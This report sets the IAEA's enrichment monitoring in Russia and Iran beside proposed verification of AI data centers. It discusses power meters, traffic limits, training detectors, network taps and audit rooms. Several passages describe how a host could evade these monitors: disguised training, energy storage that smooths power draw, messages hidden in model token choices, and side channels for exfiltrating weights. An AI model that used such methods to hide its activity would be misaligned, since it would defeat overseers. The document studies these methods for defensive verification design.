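Iran began to cut back its commitments on 8 May 2019, a year after the United States had left the deal. On 7 July it gave the IAEA new design information for the main Natanz plant, which listed enrichment of up to 5 percent, and the next day it said the actual level was about 4.5 percent. The same day, the agency used its online monitors to verify that the enrichment was above 3.67 percent and also took samples, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2019).

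The monitor detected the kind of breach it was there to detect, but the test was easy. Iran had announced the change a day earlier, and the signal was clear. In the worked example for the monitor, a rise in enrichment from 3.5 to 4.5 percent would lift the count from 12 a second to about 14.6, which the detector could distinguish from random variation in about a minute. The episode does not show how the monitor would have performed against an operator who was trying to hide something.

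The agency kept its full access until early 2021. In a letter of 15 February, quoted by the IAEA (2021), Iran listed the voluntary measures that it would stop on 23 February, among them "use of modern technologies and long term presence of IAEA". Under a temporary agreement between the two sides, the agency's equipment kept running and its staff serviced it every three months, but the data stayed in Iran under seal. The agency was to recover the data if Iran returned to its commitments. For 470 days the monitor measured the gas at Natanz, but nobody at the agency could read the results. Inspectors still visited the enrichment plants regularly, though they lost the right to daily access on request.

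The arrangement collapsed in a single week. *Iran Pulls U.N. Nuke Cameras in Possible "Fatal Blow" to Deal* (Gambrell, 2022) reports that on 8 June 2022 the IAEA's governing board censured Iran for failing to explain the nuclear material at the three undeclared sites, which no meter covered. Because of the dispute, Iran's atomic energy organization announced the same day that it was switching off the Natanz monitor and a flow meter. *Iran Stops IAEA’s Beyond Safeguards Cameras* (IRNA, 2022), a dispatch from the state news agency, gives the official reason, that the IAEA had treated Iran's goodwill as a duty.

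Iran also wrote to the agency, naming the Natanz monitor and asking for inspectors to be present when the equipment was removed. From 9 to 11 June the inspectors removed 27 cameras, the monitor at the main Natanz plant and a flow monitor at a heavy-water plant. They stored it all at the sites under IAEA seals.

Some monitoring returned after a joint statement in March 2023, but Grossi called it "a fraction of what we envisaged". Besides the two new enrichment monitors, the agency installed cameras in workshops at Isfahan that made centrifuge parts, but according to the IAEA (2023), it had no access to the recordings.

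| Period | Monitor at the main Natanz plant | What the IAEA could learn about that plant |
|---|---|---|
| January 2016 – February 2021 | Running | Current readings, samples, daily access |
| February 2021 – June 2022 | Running, with its data sealed in Iran | Samples and regular visits |
| June 2022 – June 2025 | In storage at the site from June 2022 | Samples and regular visits |
| Since June 2025 | Condition unknown | Nothing from inside the plant |

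### The 2025 strikes and access in late 2026

On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States joined in before the campaign ended on 24 June. Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan were among the targets. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with it, according to Vestnik Kavkaza's *Moscow, Tehran, Beijing name condition for IAEA operations resumption in Iran* (2026). In November, Radio Farda (2025) reported that inspectors had since visited some undamaged sites.

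The strikes also prevented the first inspection of another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Iran had told the agency about it on 12 June, and inspectors were due there the next day. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access*, reports that inspectors have never seen the plant and cannot confirm its location. Diplomats suspect it is in a tunnel network that the strikes targeted.

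A second war began on 28 February 2026. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* says nuclear facilities have been hit again, but The Times of Israel's *US, European powers press Iran to end ‘stonewalling’ on nuclear site inspections* says there have been no major strikes on them since 2025. Since February the agency has inspected only Bushehr, an undamaged power reactor. In September its board referred Iran to the UN Security Council, the first such referral in 20 years.

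By mid-November 2026 the agency could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared nuclear material out of weapons work. Iran's deputy foreign minister said on 15 November that inspectors would not return to the damaged sites until the war was definitively over and Iran's conditions had been met (La Nouvelle Tribune, *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA*, 2026). He suggested the request for access was probably a way to find out how well American weapons had worked. At the board's meeting a few days later, Iran asked whether immediate inspections could have any purpose except to gather intelligence for another attack (Lebanon24, 2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied that no technical obstacle kept the inspectors out and accused Iran of stonewalling.

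Whatever Iran's motives, a narrow meter does not resolve the objection. Reporting only the enrichment protects the design of the centrifuges but still reveals that gas is flowing in a particular building, which is what an attacker would want to know.

### Why one program finished and the other did not

Monitoring in Russia ended in 2013, when the last of the HEU had gone through the tees. The meters had nothing left to measure, so neither side had to decide whether to keep them. Until then, Russia was paid each year for the uranium it delivered, and expelling the Americans would have put the next payment at risk. Iran had promised to limit its enrichment for 15 years, but the United States withdrew from the deal after little more than two, and by 2022 Iran had much less to lose by removing the monitor.

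The legal status of the cameras and the monitor also mattered, because Iran's letter of June 2022 described them as going beyond its safeguards agreement. Iran could end these extra measures and still claim to be keeping the agreement, and inspectors kept visiting Natanz for three more years. Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026) reports that the four Western governments now argue that no state may suspend a safeguards agreement on its own, but that argument could not be made about the monitor.

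The two records also differ in how long they stay useful. The 2003 readings from Novouralsk are still evidence that Russia diluted a certain amount of HEU, and American reactors have since used up much of that uranium. The 2018 readings from Natanz are evidence only about that year. Iran kept its centrifuges and the ability to build more, so the assurance began to weaken when the readings stopped.

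### What a gap in the record costs

Inspectors lost what they call "continuity of knowledge". They start from an inventory they have checked themselves, and cameras, seals and meters record every change to it. As long as the record is unbroken, they know the current inventory without recounting it. If the record breaks, they have to recount, which works only for items they can find.

A short break can be repaired. When the equipment came out, the IAEA thought that it could still check Iran's declarations if it reinstalled everything within three to four weeks and the stored data remained under seal. Anything longer would need much stricter inspections. By its September 2022 report more than 12 weeks had passed, and the IAEA set out what a repair would involve:

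1. Iran would have to hand over all its records for the missing period, and the agency would have to check that they were consistent.
2. The agency would need additional inspection powers, including those of the Additional Protocol.
3. It would have to establish that the data its equipment had stored from February 2021 to June 2022 were complete and accurate.

Even if all this succeeded, the agency expected "considerable challenges" in matching Iran's declared centrifuges and heavy water to what had existed before February 2021. An incident at a centrifuge workshop in Karaj in June 2021 had already damaged cameras and destroyed some of the stored recordings. The agency could not install replacement cameras until December, and it was not certain that the workshop had produced nothing in the meantime.

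The Natanz monitor's data would have been the easiest to review. One reading every two hours for 470 days is about 5,600 numbers, which a computer could compare with the plant's records almost at once. The camera footage would have taken far longer. *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2022) describes reviewing about a year and a half of it as an enormous task.

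Losing the monitor probably did less harm than losing the cameras. Enriched uranium stays in its cylinder, and an inspector can weigh and sample it later. The agency verified about 4,095 kilograms of UF6 from the main Natanz plant this way between February 2021 and the September 2022 report, without readings from the monitor. It could only estimate what was still inside the machines, and a brief rise in enrichment could have been hidden when the gas mixed with less enriched gas in a cylinder. But if a centrifuge rotor leaves a workshop unrecorded, inspectors have nothing to weigh later. When Grossi told the board in March 2024 what the agency had lost track of, he listed centrifuges and their parts, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate, but not enriched uranium (IAEA, 2024).

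The strikes added enriched uranium to the list. The agency had last placed 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent at the bombed sites, and it estimates this is enough for up to ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. Little enrichment work remains. By the separative work formula, taking 44 kilograms of it to 90 percent would need about 77 units. Under ideal conditions, a single cascade of 174 IR-6 centrifuges, one of Iran's newer models, could do that in about four weeks at the low end of Iran Watch's capacity estimates. A hidden plant could therefore be very small.

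The agency can still partly rebuild this inventory because it had a verified figure just before the strikes. If inspectors got in and found 440 kilograms, they would know that nearly all of it was there. If they found 400, the missing 41 kilograms would be almost enough for one weapon, and they would have to judge, without help from any enrichment monitor, whether the bombing had scattered it or someone had taken it. The agency also cannot tell whether the Natanz monitor and its 470 days of readings, which it left in storage in Iran, survived the bombing.

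## What a meter in an AI data center could measure

An AI data center holds thousands of specialized processors, called AI chips or GPUs, used mainly for training and inference. Training produces a model by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Inference runs the finished model to answer people's requests. Most chips that do one can also do the other, so an inspector could not tell which was happening by looking at the racks. As in Russia and Iran, the parties would need to find a quantity to measure that changes when the host breaks its promise.

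### What the owner protects and what it might promise

The weights are the owner's most valuable secret. A competitor who copied them would have the model without paying to train it, and a trillion weights at 2 bytes each take up 2 terabytes and fit on one hard drive. The owner also guards its training methods, meaning the model's design, data and settings. Customers' requests can contain secrets too, such as medical records or unpublished code. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, counts all of these as highly sensitive.

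The meter in a uranium enrichment plant could sit on a pipe some distance from the secret machinery. In a data center, the cables carry the secrets, and an instrument that read the traffic could pick up model weights and customers' requests. A narrow meter would therefore have to measure the amount of traffic and ignore its content.

A meter alone therefore can't check many of the promises an agreement might contain. Baker, Kulp and colleagues list possible rules such as testing powerful models for dangerous abilities, halting work on a model whose risks are unmanageable, or limiting military models. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft on agreements between rival states, adds rules that would allow only approved models and ban certain uses. Checking such rules requires knowing which model ran and what it did. The draft calls totals such as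 the number of training operations too coarse for this, and proposes network taps with commitments and re-computation instead.

Two possible promises concern the amount or broad type of work. One is a cap on the size of a training run, which resembles Russia's promise to blend a declared quantity. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) cites an American executive order, in force from October 2023 to January 2025, that made developers report runs of more than 10^26 operations (single additions or multiplications). The other promise is to run only inference at a site, which resembles Iran's enrichment ceiling.

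### Site power sets a ceiling

All of a site's electricity enters through a few cables, so a meter there needs no access to the computer rooms. Its reading gives an upper limit on how much computing the site could have done.

Suppose that a site draws 100 megawatts, that each chip accounts for 1.4 kilowatts including its share of cooling and other equipment, and that each chip can do 10^15 operations a second. These are round figures for illustration. The site can run

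100,000,000 W / 1,400 W ≈ 71,400 chips

and in 90 days, or 7.78 million seconds, those chips can do at most

71,400 × 10^15 × 7.78 × 10^6 ≈ 5.6 × 10^26 operations.

At full power, the site would pass 10^26 operations in about 16 days. A 10-megawatt site would need about 160 days, so a power reading could show that it had not done such a run within a 90-day period. The larger site could have done five forbidden runs in that time, and the meter could have shown much the same figure if the site had spent all 90 days answering customers.

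The ceiling also depends on the chips. Chips that did twice as much work per watt would double it, so the monitoring party has to know which kind the data center uses. The parties would also have to agree on what counts as an operation, because a chip's peak speed depends on the number format. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) lists peak speeds for NVIDIA's A100, an older AI chip, of 19.5 trillion operations a second on 32-bit numbers in its ordinary circuits, 312 trillion on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit integers.

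They also asked whether the number of operations a chip has done can be worked out from the energy it uses. They ran matrix multiplications, the main arithmetic of AI, on an A100 in 60 combinations of number format, data location and data values. Energy use ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. In 90 days, a 100-megawatt site uses about 7.8 × 10^14 joules. If all of that went into arithmetic at those rates, it would be enough for between 4 × 10^25 and 10^27 operations, a range that includes the reporting threshold.

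At the blending tee, a gram of uranium-235 counted the same in every pipe, so the readings had to add up. In a chip, the energy per operation varies, and an operator can hide work in the difference. Suppose an A100 spends 42 percent of its time on declared 16-bit work, which comes to 131 trillion operations a second. Each operation could legitimately use from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, depending on the values being multiplied. If the operator runs the operations that use the least energy, the monitoring party still has to allow for those that use the most, which leaves 143 watts unexplained. Uncertainty about the chip's idle power adds 41 watts. Hidden 8-bit operations use about 0.51 picojoules each, so those 184 watts could power about 360 trillion of them a second, which is 1.16 times the chip's full 16-bit capacity.

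This is a worst case, because it assumes the operator can reach every favorable extreme at once. Kimpson and colleagues also constructed a schedule that hid work equal to 0.41 of capacity. Under the tightest restrictions they considered, including the right to rerun the declared work under the same conditions, the worst case fell to 0.059. If those fractions held at the 100-megawatt site, 0.41 would be 2.3 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, well above the threshold, and 0.059 would be 3.3 × 10^25, well below it. So a power meter could help enforce a cap, but only alongside checks on the declared work that go far beyond reading a meter.

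The more often a meter reports, the more it reveals about the owner. A monthly total shows roughly how large and busy the site is. A reading every half second could show when a training run started and stopped, and how often its steps repeated. Kimpson, Baker and Graham note in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) that the frequency of these steps varies with the model's size, the hardware and how the engineers divide the work among chips.

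### Traffic between groups of chips

A large training run uses many groups of chips. In a common arrangement, each group works on its own share of the data, and the groups then exchange the changes each would make to the weights, so that every copy of the model stays the same. These updates are much larger than an answer to a customer, which is only a few kilobytes of text. A meter that counted the bytes passing through the cables between groups, without reading them, might therefore distinguish training from inference.

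Suppose that a group of 72 chips sends out text at 2 kilobytes a second per chip, for a total of 144 kilobytes a second. Updates for a trillion-weight model at 2 bytes each come to 2 terabytes. At the text rate, one exchange would take

2 × 10^12 / 144,000 ≈ 1.4 × 10^7 seconds, or about 160 days.

Training often runs at about one step per second. A run that exchanged full updates at every step would send data at about 14 million times the text rate, so even a meter with the 25 percent error of the Russian flow monitor would be far more accurate than necessary.

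The limit also caps what one group can do alone. Seventy-two chips at 10^15 operations a second would need 44 years to reach 10^26 operations. But the meter has to sit between groups, not inside them. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that bandwidth inside a server distinguishes training from inference, because both spread their work over neighboring chips. A larger group can also do more training without sending traffic through a meter.

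Legitimate traffic also includes images and long documents from customers. Some operators use separate servers to read requests and to write answers, and those servers must pass intermediate results to each other. An owner who served customers in these ways would ask for a higher limit. A limit a thousand times higher would cut the time for one exchange from 160 days to less than four hours.

Shrinking each exchange a thousandfold would have the same effect, because the bandwidth a training run needs is the size of each exchange divided by the time between exchanges. Researchers can work on both, so a bandwidth limit could become too loose without anyone tampering with the meter, though training that communicates less may learn less efficiently. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favors an international halt to the most dangerous AI development, lists bandwidth limits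 among the ways to prevent large training runs. However, MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's report warns that advances in distributed training make indirect methods like this hard to secure against cheating.

Even a count of total bytes would show roughly how much text the owner is selling. If the meter recorded each burst separately, a 2-terabyte burst would suggest a model with a trillion weights, and the owner may want to keep that size secret. A meter that reported only whether traffic had stayed under the limit would hide both, much as Urenco wanted CEMO to report only yes or no.

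### Counting chips

The Iran deal limited the number of centrifuges as well as the enrichment of the gas, and an AI agreement could limit the number of chips. Under the assumptions used for the 100-megawatt site, a run of 10^26 operations in 90 days would take at least 12,900 chips. Counting the chips would also help check the power reading. If inspectors found 40,000 chips at a site drawing enough power for 71,400, the owner would have to explain where the rest of the electricity was going.

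MIRI describes two ways to count chips. Inspectors could visit, check the chips for tampering and leave cameras behind. Or the chips could answer signals from several distant servers, and the delays in their answers would show roughly where each chip was. The second method depends on a secret key inside each chip, and a capable state might extract the key and use it to answer from somewhere else.

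Like the power reading, the chip count does not show what the chips are used for. Knowing a chip's status helps somewhat, since a chip that is switched off is not training, but a busy chip could be training or doing other work. Scher and Thiergart considered looking for jobs that occupy thousands of chips for many days, as large training runs do. They thought this was unlikely to work between states, because a government that controlled the whole site could split one large job into several that looked harmless.

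A count also covers only the chips that inspectors know about, just as the Natanz monitor measured only the gas in its own pipe. Baker, Kulp and colleagues treat the search for hidden data centers as a separate task. For known chips, the meter mainly reveals commercial information, because a competitor can tell from the number of chips and the share in use how much the owner can sell.

MIRI suggests instead designing chips that can only do inference, so that verification would mean checking hardware rather than behavior. Some companies already sell chips specialized for inference, but MIRI thinks a determined state might still manage to train on them.

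### Experiments on telling training from inference

Because totals do not show what the chips are doing, researchers have looked for patterns. Training and inference both include a forward pass, in which the chips run the model on data. Only training follows this with a backward pass, in which the chips work out how each weight should change, and an optimizer update, in which they change the weights.

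Four studies from 2026 tested whether a monitor could detect the difference. Rahman and Tajdari used counters that NVIDIA builds into its chips. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp clamped their own current probe around a chip's power cables. Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated a meter on a whole site. Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* also used a current probe, but looked for any departure from the work the operator had declared.

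| Study | Signal | Test | Undisguised training | Hardest case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine built-in counters, read once a second | 1,404 runs on 9 GPU models | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current, read 10 million times a second | 930 five-second recordings on one H200 chip | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected; at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson, Baker and Graham | Site power, read 20 times a second | Simulated five-minute recordings | At least 96% detected | 27% detected; at least 87% over a day |
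| Kimpson | Current, read 200,000 times a second | 23.4 hours on one H200 chip | At least 99.9% flagged | 0% with corrupted reference recordings |

None of these studies tested a meter for traffic between groups of chips. The closest is the study by Rahman and Tajdari, whose counters included data passing between a chip and its host computer, along with power, temperature and memory use. Their classifier, a random forest, combined the votes of 400 decision trees built from labeled examples. It detected at least 99.6 percent of disguised training that ran on several chips at once. They attribute this partly to communication between the chips, although none of the nine counters measured the direct links that chips use for it.

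Researchers developed 20 families of methods for disguising training over five rounds and retrained the classifier after each round. The classifier scored lowest when the evader could study its previous version and hide small updates among long stretches of inference. It also raised false alarms in about 3 percent of cases without training. If that rate held for every chip at the 100-megawatt site, the classifier would wrongly flag more than 2,000 chips at any moment.

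The counters are also part of the chip, which in an inspection belongs to the host. Rahman and Tajdari stress that their result holds only if nobody can forge the readings. OLEM had the same weakness when it relied on the operator's pressure gauge, but here all the data come from the host's equipment.

The probe that Gargiulo and Kulp used avoids this problem. They recorded 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work, and tested the detector on models that were new to it. The most recognizable part of training was the optimizer update, when the current dips briefly because the chip is mostly waiting for its memory. Their attempts to disguise training slowed it by 28 to 69 percent.

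The 97 percent figure may not carry over to other sites. Kimpson ran their two published detectors on his own recordings from the same type of chip. The detector built from ordinary recordings mistook only 2.4 percent of prompt reading, a normal part of inference, for training, but it missed one disguised training run entirely. The version they had strengthened against disguises caught that run but labeled all of the prompt reading as training. The two teams processed their signals differently, which may explain part of the failure, but real sites would differ too.

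A probe this close to a chip can also expose secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that used physical signals to recover a model's design and weights, and others that reconstructed users' text. Their detector worked nearly as well with 1/256 as many readings, so a monitoring party could agree to use a much slower probe. None of these studies tested whether a slower probe would still leak this information.

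### What a site meter might detect

A site meter can detect training because thousands of chips work in step. They compute at high power, then exchange data at lower power, and repeat this cycle about once a second. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes training over longer periods as a fairly steady load that can drop toward 20 to 25 percent of full power within seconds and recover just as fast, while inference demand fluctuates at random.

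Kimpson and colleagues wrote a program to look for the one-second rhythm. It splits five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures how strongly the power fluctuates at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second. It then searches for a frequency that stands out in piece after piece. Real training speeds up and slows down as chips overheat or network links clog, so the program lets the frequency drift but penalizes large jumps. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second, because averaging over a full second would smooth away the rhythm.

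At a setting that gave false alarms in 1 percent of five-minute periods, the program would raise about three false alarms a day at an innocent site. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the evidence over a day, so that the test wrongly flagged only about one innocent site in a thousand. The most effective disguise varied how much work each step contained. It hid 73 percent of the five-minute periods, but the day-long test still caught 87 percent of the runs. In a small trial, the disguise required 93 percent more computation to train a model equally well.

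All of the site readings came from a model of data-center power. The team built the inference half of that model itself and had not checked it against measurements. It also left out a simple countermeasure, energy storage between the chips and the meter. If a 100-megawatt load dropped by 30 percent for a third of every second, smoothing it would take only about 2 kilowatt-hours of storage, though the equipment would have to absorb and release power at many megawatts every second. Owners may install such equipment anyway, because these swings cause problems for the electricity grid. Kimpson and colleagues suggest moving the meter to the chips' side of the storage or adding a meter to the storage itself. Either change would bring the monitoring party further into the site.

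### No equivalent of the 186 keV gamma ray

The enrichment monitors in Russia and Iran counted the 186 keV gamma rays that uranium-235 emits. An operator could shield the detector from these rays, but could not change their energy or the number that each gram of uranium-235 emits.

A forbidden computation has no such physical signature. Training and inference both consist mainly of multiplications and additions on the same circuits, and the electric current does not show what a multiplication is for. The dip during the update and the one-second rhythm come from how engineers arrange training for efficiency. If they arrange it differently, the signal changes. The experiments therefore largely measure how much extra computation a disguise requires. At the 100-megawatt site, a disguise that required 93 percent more computation would stretch a 10^26-operation run from about 16 days to 31. A government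 might accept that delay, though perhaps not the 87 percent chance of detection in a single day.

The signals can also appear without the forbidden activity. Kimpson included training runs in which the chips went through every step but discarded each update, so no model learned anything, and his detector flagged them just as it flagged real training. In the site simulations, a non-AI program with a similar cycle could also set off the alarm, and some kinds of bulk inference might too.

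A cap on the size of training runs raises a further problem, because size is a total that builds up over weeks, perhaps across several sites. By contrast, a detector on a pipe would register gas enriched to 20 percent within seconds, because enrichment is a property of the gas passing at that moment. A permitted small run and the first days of a forbidden large one can produce the same readings, so the monitoring party also needs to know which work belongs to which run.

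Kimpson therefore asked instead whether a chip was doing only what its operator had declared. He recorded the current while the chip processed prompts, generated answers and sat idle, and built a detector from those recordings alone. He then hid training in the declared inference, in episodes lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The detector found all 188 episodes that he scored, typically within 3 seconds.

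Kimpson compares the recordings to the templates proposed for checking warheads. Inspectors would compare each item with a reference warhead, but it is hard to prove that the reference is genuine. The recordings have a similar problem, because the operator controls the chip while they are made and could run training at the same time. In one test, Kimpson added 18 five-second pieces of training to the 340 pieces that set the alarm level. The detector then missed every piece of the best-hidden run and gave no sign that anything was wrong.

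The recordings also have to cover every kind of declared work. When Kimpson left out prompt reading, the detector flagged all of it. When the reference recordings came from a few minutes on one day, the detector wrongly flagged 29 percent of the same work on other days. Kimpson tested a single chip running one small model with 168 million weights. A commercial site might serve many models and change them often, and someone would have to record and supervise each change.

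An alarm from such a detector means only that the work was undeclared. Kimpson likens it to an anomaly in IAEA safeguards, which prompts an inquiry but does not by itself prove a violation. His detector raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if every chip at the 100-megawatt site raised alarms that often, inspectors would have about 8,000 alarms to investigate every hour.

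## Building and installing a data-center meter

The uranium meters protected their hosts' secrets because they measured so little. An enrichment monitor counted gamma rays, and no analyst could work out the shape of a centrifuge rotor from those counts. Nobody has found an equally narrow measurement that shows what AI chips are doing. Kimpson and colleagues used power readings to set a tight limit on how much work could be hidden, but only by assuming, among other things, that the monitoring party could rerun the declared work.

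Rerunning work requires a record of it, so some researchers propose a meter that records nearly everything but reveals almost nothing. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a 2026 working draft by Naci Cankaya of MIRI, gives the fullest description. Cankaya published it to invite corrections, and it lists many unanswered questions.

### From copied traffic to a verdict

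The overview divides a data center into sealed units of perhaps a few hundred chips each. Chips within a unit exchange data freely. All other data, including customers' requests, the model's answers and stored files, enters or leaves the unit through a few optical fibers, and the instruments go on those fibers.

1. A network tap copies the traffic on each fiber and calculates a hash of every group of data packets. A hash is a short string of digits. Changing one character of the data changes the string unpredictably, and nobody can work back from the string to the data. It therefore serves as a commitment, a fingerprint that fixes the record without revealing it.
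2. The tap sends the monitoring party the hashes and nothing else. A glass splitter in the outgoing fiber gives the host an identical copy, and the host recalculates the hashes from its own copy of the traffic to confirm this.
3. The host keeps the traffic and writes a manifest, a list of what each run of hashes stands for, such as a reply to a customer or a file download.
4. Later, the monitoring party picks some hashes at random. The host feeds the matching traffic into an audit room, a small isolated cluster inside its own data center, along with the details needed to repeat the computation.
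5. Each side has a computer in the room that it trusts. Each computer recalculates the hashes, which shows whether the host has altered the traffic, and then has the computation repeated.
6. Software screens the work against the agreed rules, for example whether the model was on an approved list or whether the chips were training.
7. The computers compare verdicts. If they agree, a short result leaves through another split fiber. When nothing is wrong, the result can be just the list of hashes checked.

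The tap does not timestamp its hashes, because nobody could check the last digits of a precise timestamp, and a tap built to cheat could hide data in them. A flow monitor could have hidden data the same way, in the meaningless last digits of its readings. Instead of relying on timestamps from the tap, each party records when each hash arrives.

If the host cannot produce traffic that matches a hash, it fails the audit outright. If the traffic matches but the repeated computation gives a different answer, the parties have to investigate whether the host made a false declaration or the equipment malfunctioned. If the trusted computers disagree with each other, no result leaves the room. A deliberate fault could serve as a one-bit signal, so the parties would also agree on how many faults to tolerate.

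In this design, neither side has to trust the other's chips, and both inspect only simple parts such as splitters, one-way links and walls. The overview justifies this caution by citing research showing that a chip factory could plant a hidden flaw just by changing the traces of other elements in the silicon, which leaves the circuit's layout unchanged. Specialists in nuclear arms control also spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust and, according to the overview, succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

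The audit room has a precedent in CIVET, a system that analyzed radiation from nuclear warheads on simple hardware that both sides could inspect, and gave inspectors only a go or no-go answer. An audit room has a harder job, because a simple trusted computer is too slow to run a large AI model. The overview proposes that the trusted computer send the inputs to ordinary AI chips but withhold the answer that the host claimed, so that a compromised chip could not copy it. The trusted computer would then compare the chips' answer with the host's.

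### What random samples can catch

If a fraction p of the records is false and the monitoring party opens n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 3,000 samples, the monitoring party has a 95 percent chance of catching a host that falsifies one record in a thousand. That chance hardly depends on the total number of records. In the overview's example, a fleet of 200,000 chips answers about 17 billion requests a day, so 3,000 samples would be one request in 5.7 million.

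This works well against cheating in bulk. At the 100-megawatt site in the earlier examples, a thousandth of 90 days' computing is about 5.6 × 10^23 operations, less than a hundredth of the 10^26 threshold. If every record represented the same amount of work, a host could not hide a large training run among false records for long.

Random sampling is nearly useless for detecting a rare event. If an agreement banned a particular use and the host broke the ban once in a day, 3,000 samples would have about a 1 in 5.7 million chance of including that request. The monitoring party would need some other reason to examine that request.

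Sampling also covers only the traffic that the taps recorded. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, point out that taps at the edge of a data center make it hard to get the results of hidden work out, but do not directly prevent the work itself. A host could train a forbidden model inside a sealed unit without creating a record, as long as the model stayed there. The scheme therefore depends on closing every other route by which data could get out.

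### Closing the other exits

Information could leak out through the monitored fiber itself. A sender can hide a message in packet header fields that accept almost any number, or in the timing and order of packets. Cankaya and colleagues designed a tap that overwrites these header fields with random numbers. If either party chose the numbers, it could hide messages in them, so each side's generator commits to a number before either reveals its own, and the device combines the two. The device also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule.

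Hidden messages are harder to remove from the model's answers. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and often picks the next token partly at random. A dishonest host could steer those choices to encode a message. Rerunning the work with the same random numbers would expose most of this, but small rounding differences between runs would let the host explain away some mismatches. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could still get through. With 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second, that is 40 million bits a second.

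Data could also bypass the fiber through side channels. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) reviews published experiments in which ordinary memory chips sent 100,000 bits a second by radio through 15 centimeters of concrete, and purpose-built transducers sent 17 million bits a second as sound through 6 centimeters of steel. Software alone has sent 1,000 bits a second down a power line by varying how hard a processor works.

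The defense relies on a basic formula for the capacity of any channel:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the number of bits per second, B is the available range of frequencies, and S/N is the ratio of signal to noise. To limit a one-gigahertz channel to 1,000 bits per second, the defender has to keep the signal about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise. Metal walls weaken the signal, and jammers raise the noise. The monitoring party controls the jammers, so it can listen for a hidden transmitter by canceling their noise out of its own sensors or by switching them off for an instant.

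MIRI proposes such a kit for every eight racks. It includes a sheet-metal enclosure, ducts with two right-angle bends, filters on the power cables and air gaps between the racks. Cooling water would fall freely through a tank, because sound and electrical signals can travel along an unbroken column of water. A plate of tempered glass under each rack would shatter if someone drilled up from below.

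The aim is to limit leakage to a few thousand bits a second, which is much cheaper than stopping it entirely. The table shows how long it would take to move a 1-terabyte model out by each route, calculated from the published estimates.

| Route | Estimated rate | Time to move 1 terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden choices in the model's answers, with every chip busy | 40 million bits a second | About 2.3 days |
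| Side channels held to 5,000 bits a second | 5,000 bits a second | About 51 years |
| Faked hardware failures | About 1,000 bits a day | Over 10 million years |

The weakest point is therefore the monitored fiber, which could leak 8,000 times as much as the side channels. The figure of 40 million bits applies only if the host controls every answer the site produces, which a commercial host could hardly do without customers noticing. But even a hundredth of that rate would leak the model in less than eight months.

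A leak of a few thousand bits a second is tolerable when the concern is a host smuggling out its own results. The audit room needs a far stricter limit because it holds the host's secrets alongside machines that the monitoring party controls. According to the overview, even a few leaked bits could matter there. The room might be as small as three racks, so the host could guard it much more closely than a whole data center.

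### What engineers had tested by late 2026

Work published by then covered only parts of this system. Cankaya and colleagues had simulated their tap in software, and the simulation handled about 39 million bits a second. A typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 billion, about 2,500 times as much. They expect a working demonstration to cost roughly as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

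Some of the components already exist. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, uses 60 devices to copy and timestamp the traffic on its trading network. Researchers at Rice University reprogrammed a network switch to clean packet headers and timing. Unlike such equipment, which its owner trusts, a treaty tap has to satisfy two parties that distrust each other.

Builders of a first tap have to choose between programmable network cards and FPGAs, chips whose circuits an engineer can configure after manufacture. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya's report on a workshop in Berkeley, says the cards are easier to use in experiments and FPGAs have better security properties. An FPGA can do the hashing in fixed circuits, without software for an attacker to subvert. The overview favors that approach for a treaty, but says nobody has yet built a packet cleaner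 that way. It might be sensible to test the procedure with the cards and then build the final device on FPGAs, though builders would largely have to start the security work again.

Amodo Design, an engineering company that also supplied the probe for Kimpson's experiments, is investigating whether glass splitters work on the much faster links between chips. A splitter diverts some of the light, so less reaches the receiver. If splitters fail there, taps may have to stay on the slower links at the edge.

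#### Repeating a computation exactly

The best test results concern re-computation. AI chips round numbers heavily, so the order of addition affects the answer. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 is lost in rounding, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. The order depends on the chip's design, its software and how many requests it processes in a batch. Two runs of the same computation can therefore differ even when the host is honest, and a dishonest host can blame any mismatch on rounding.

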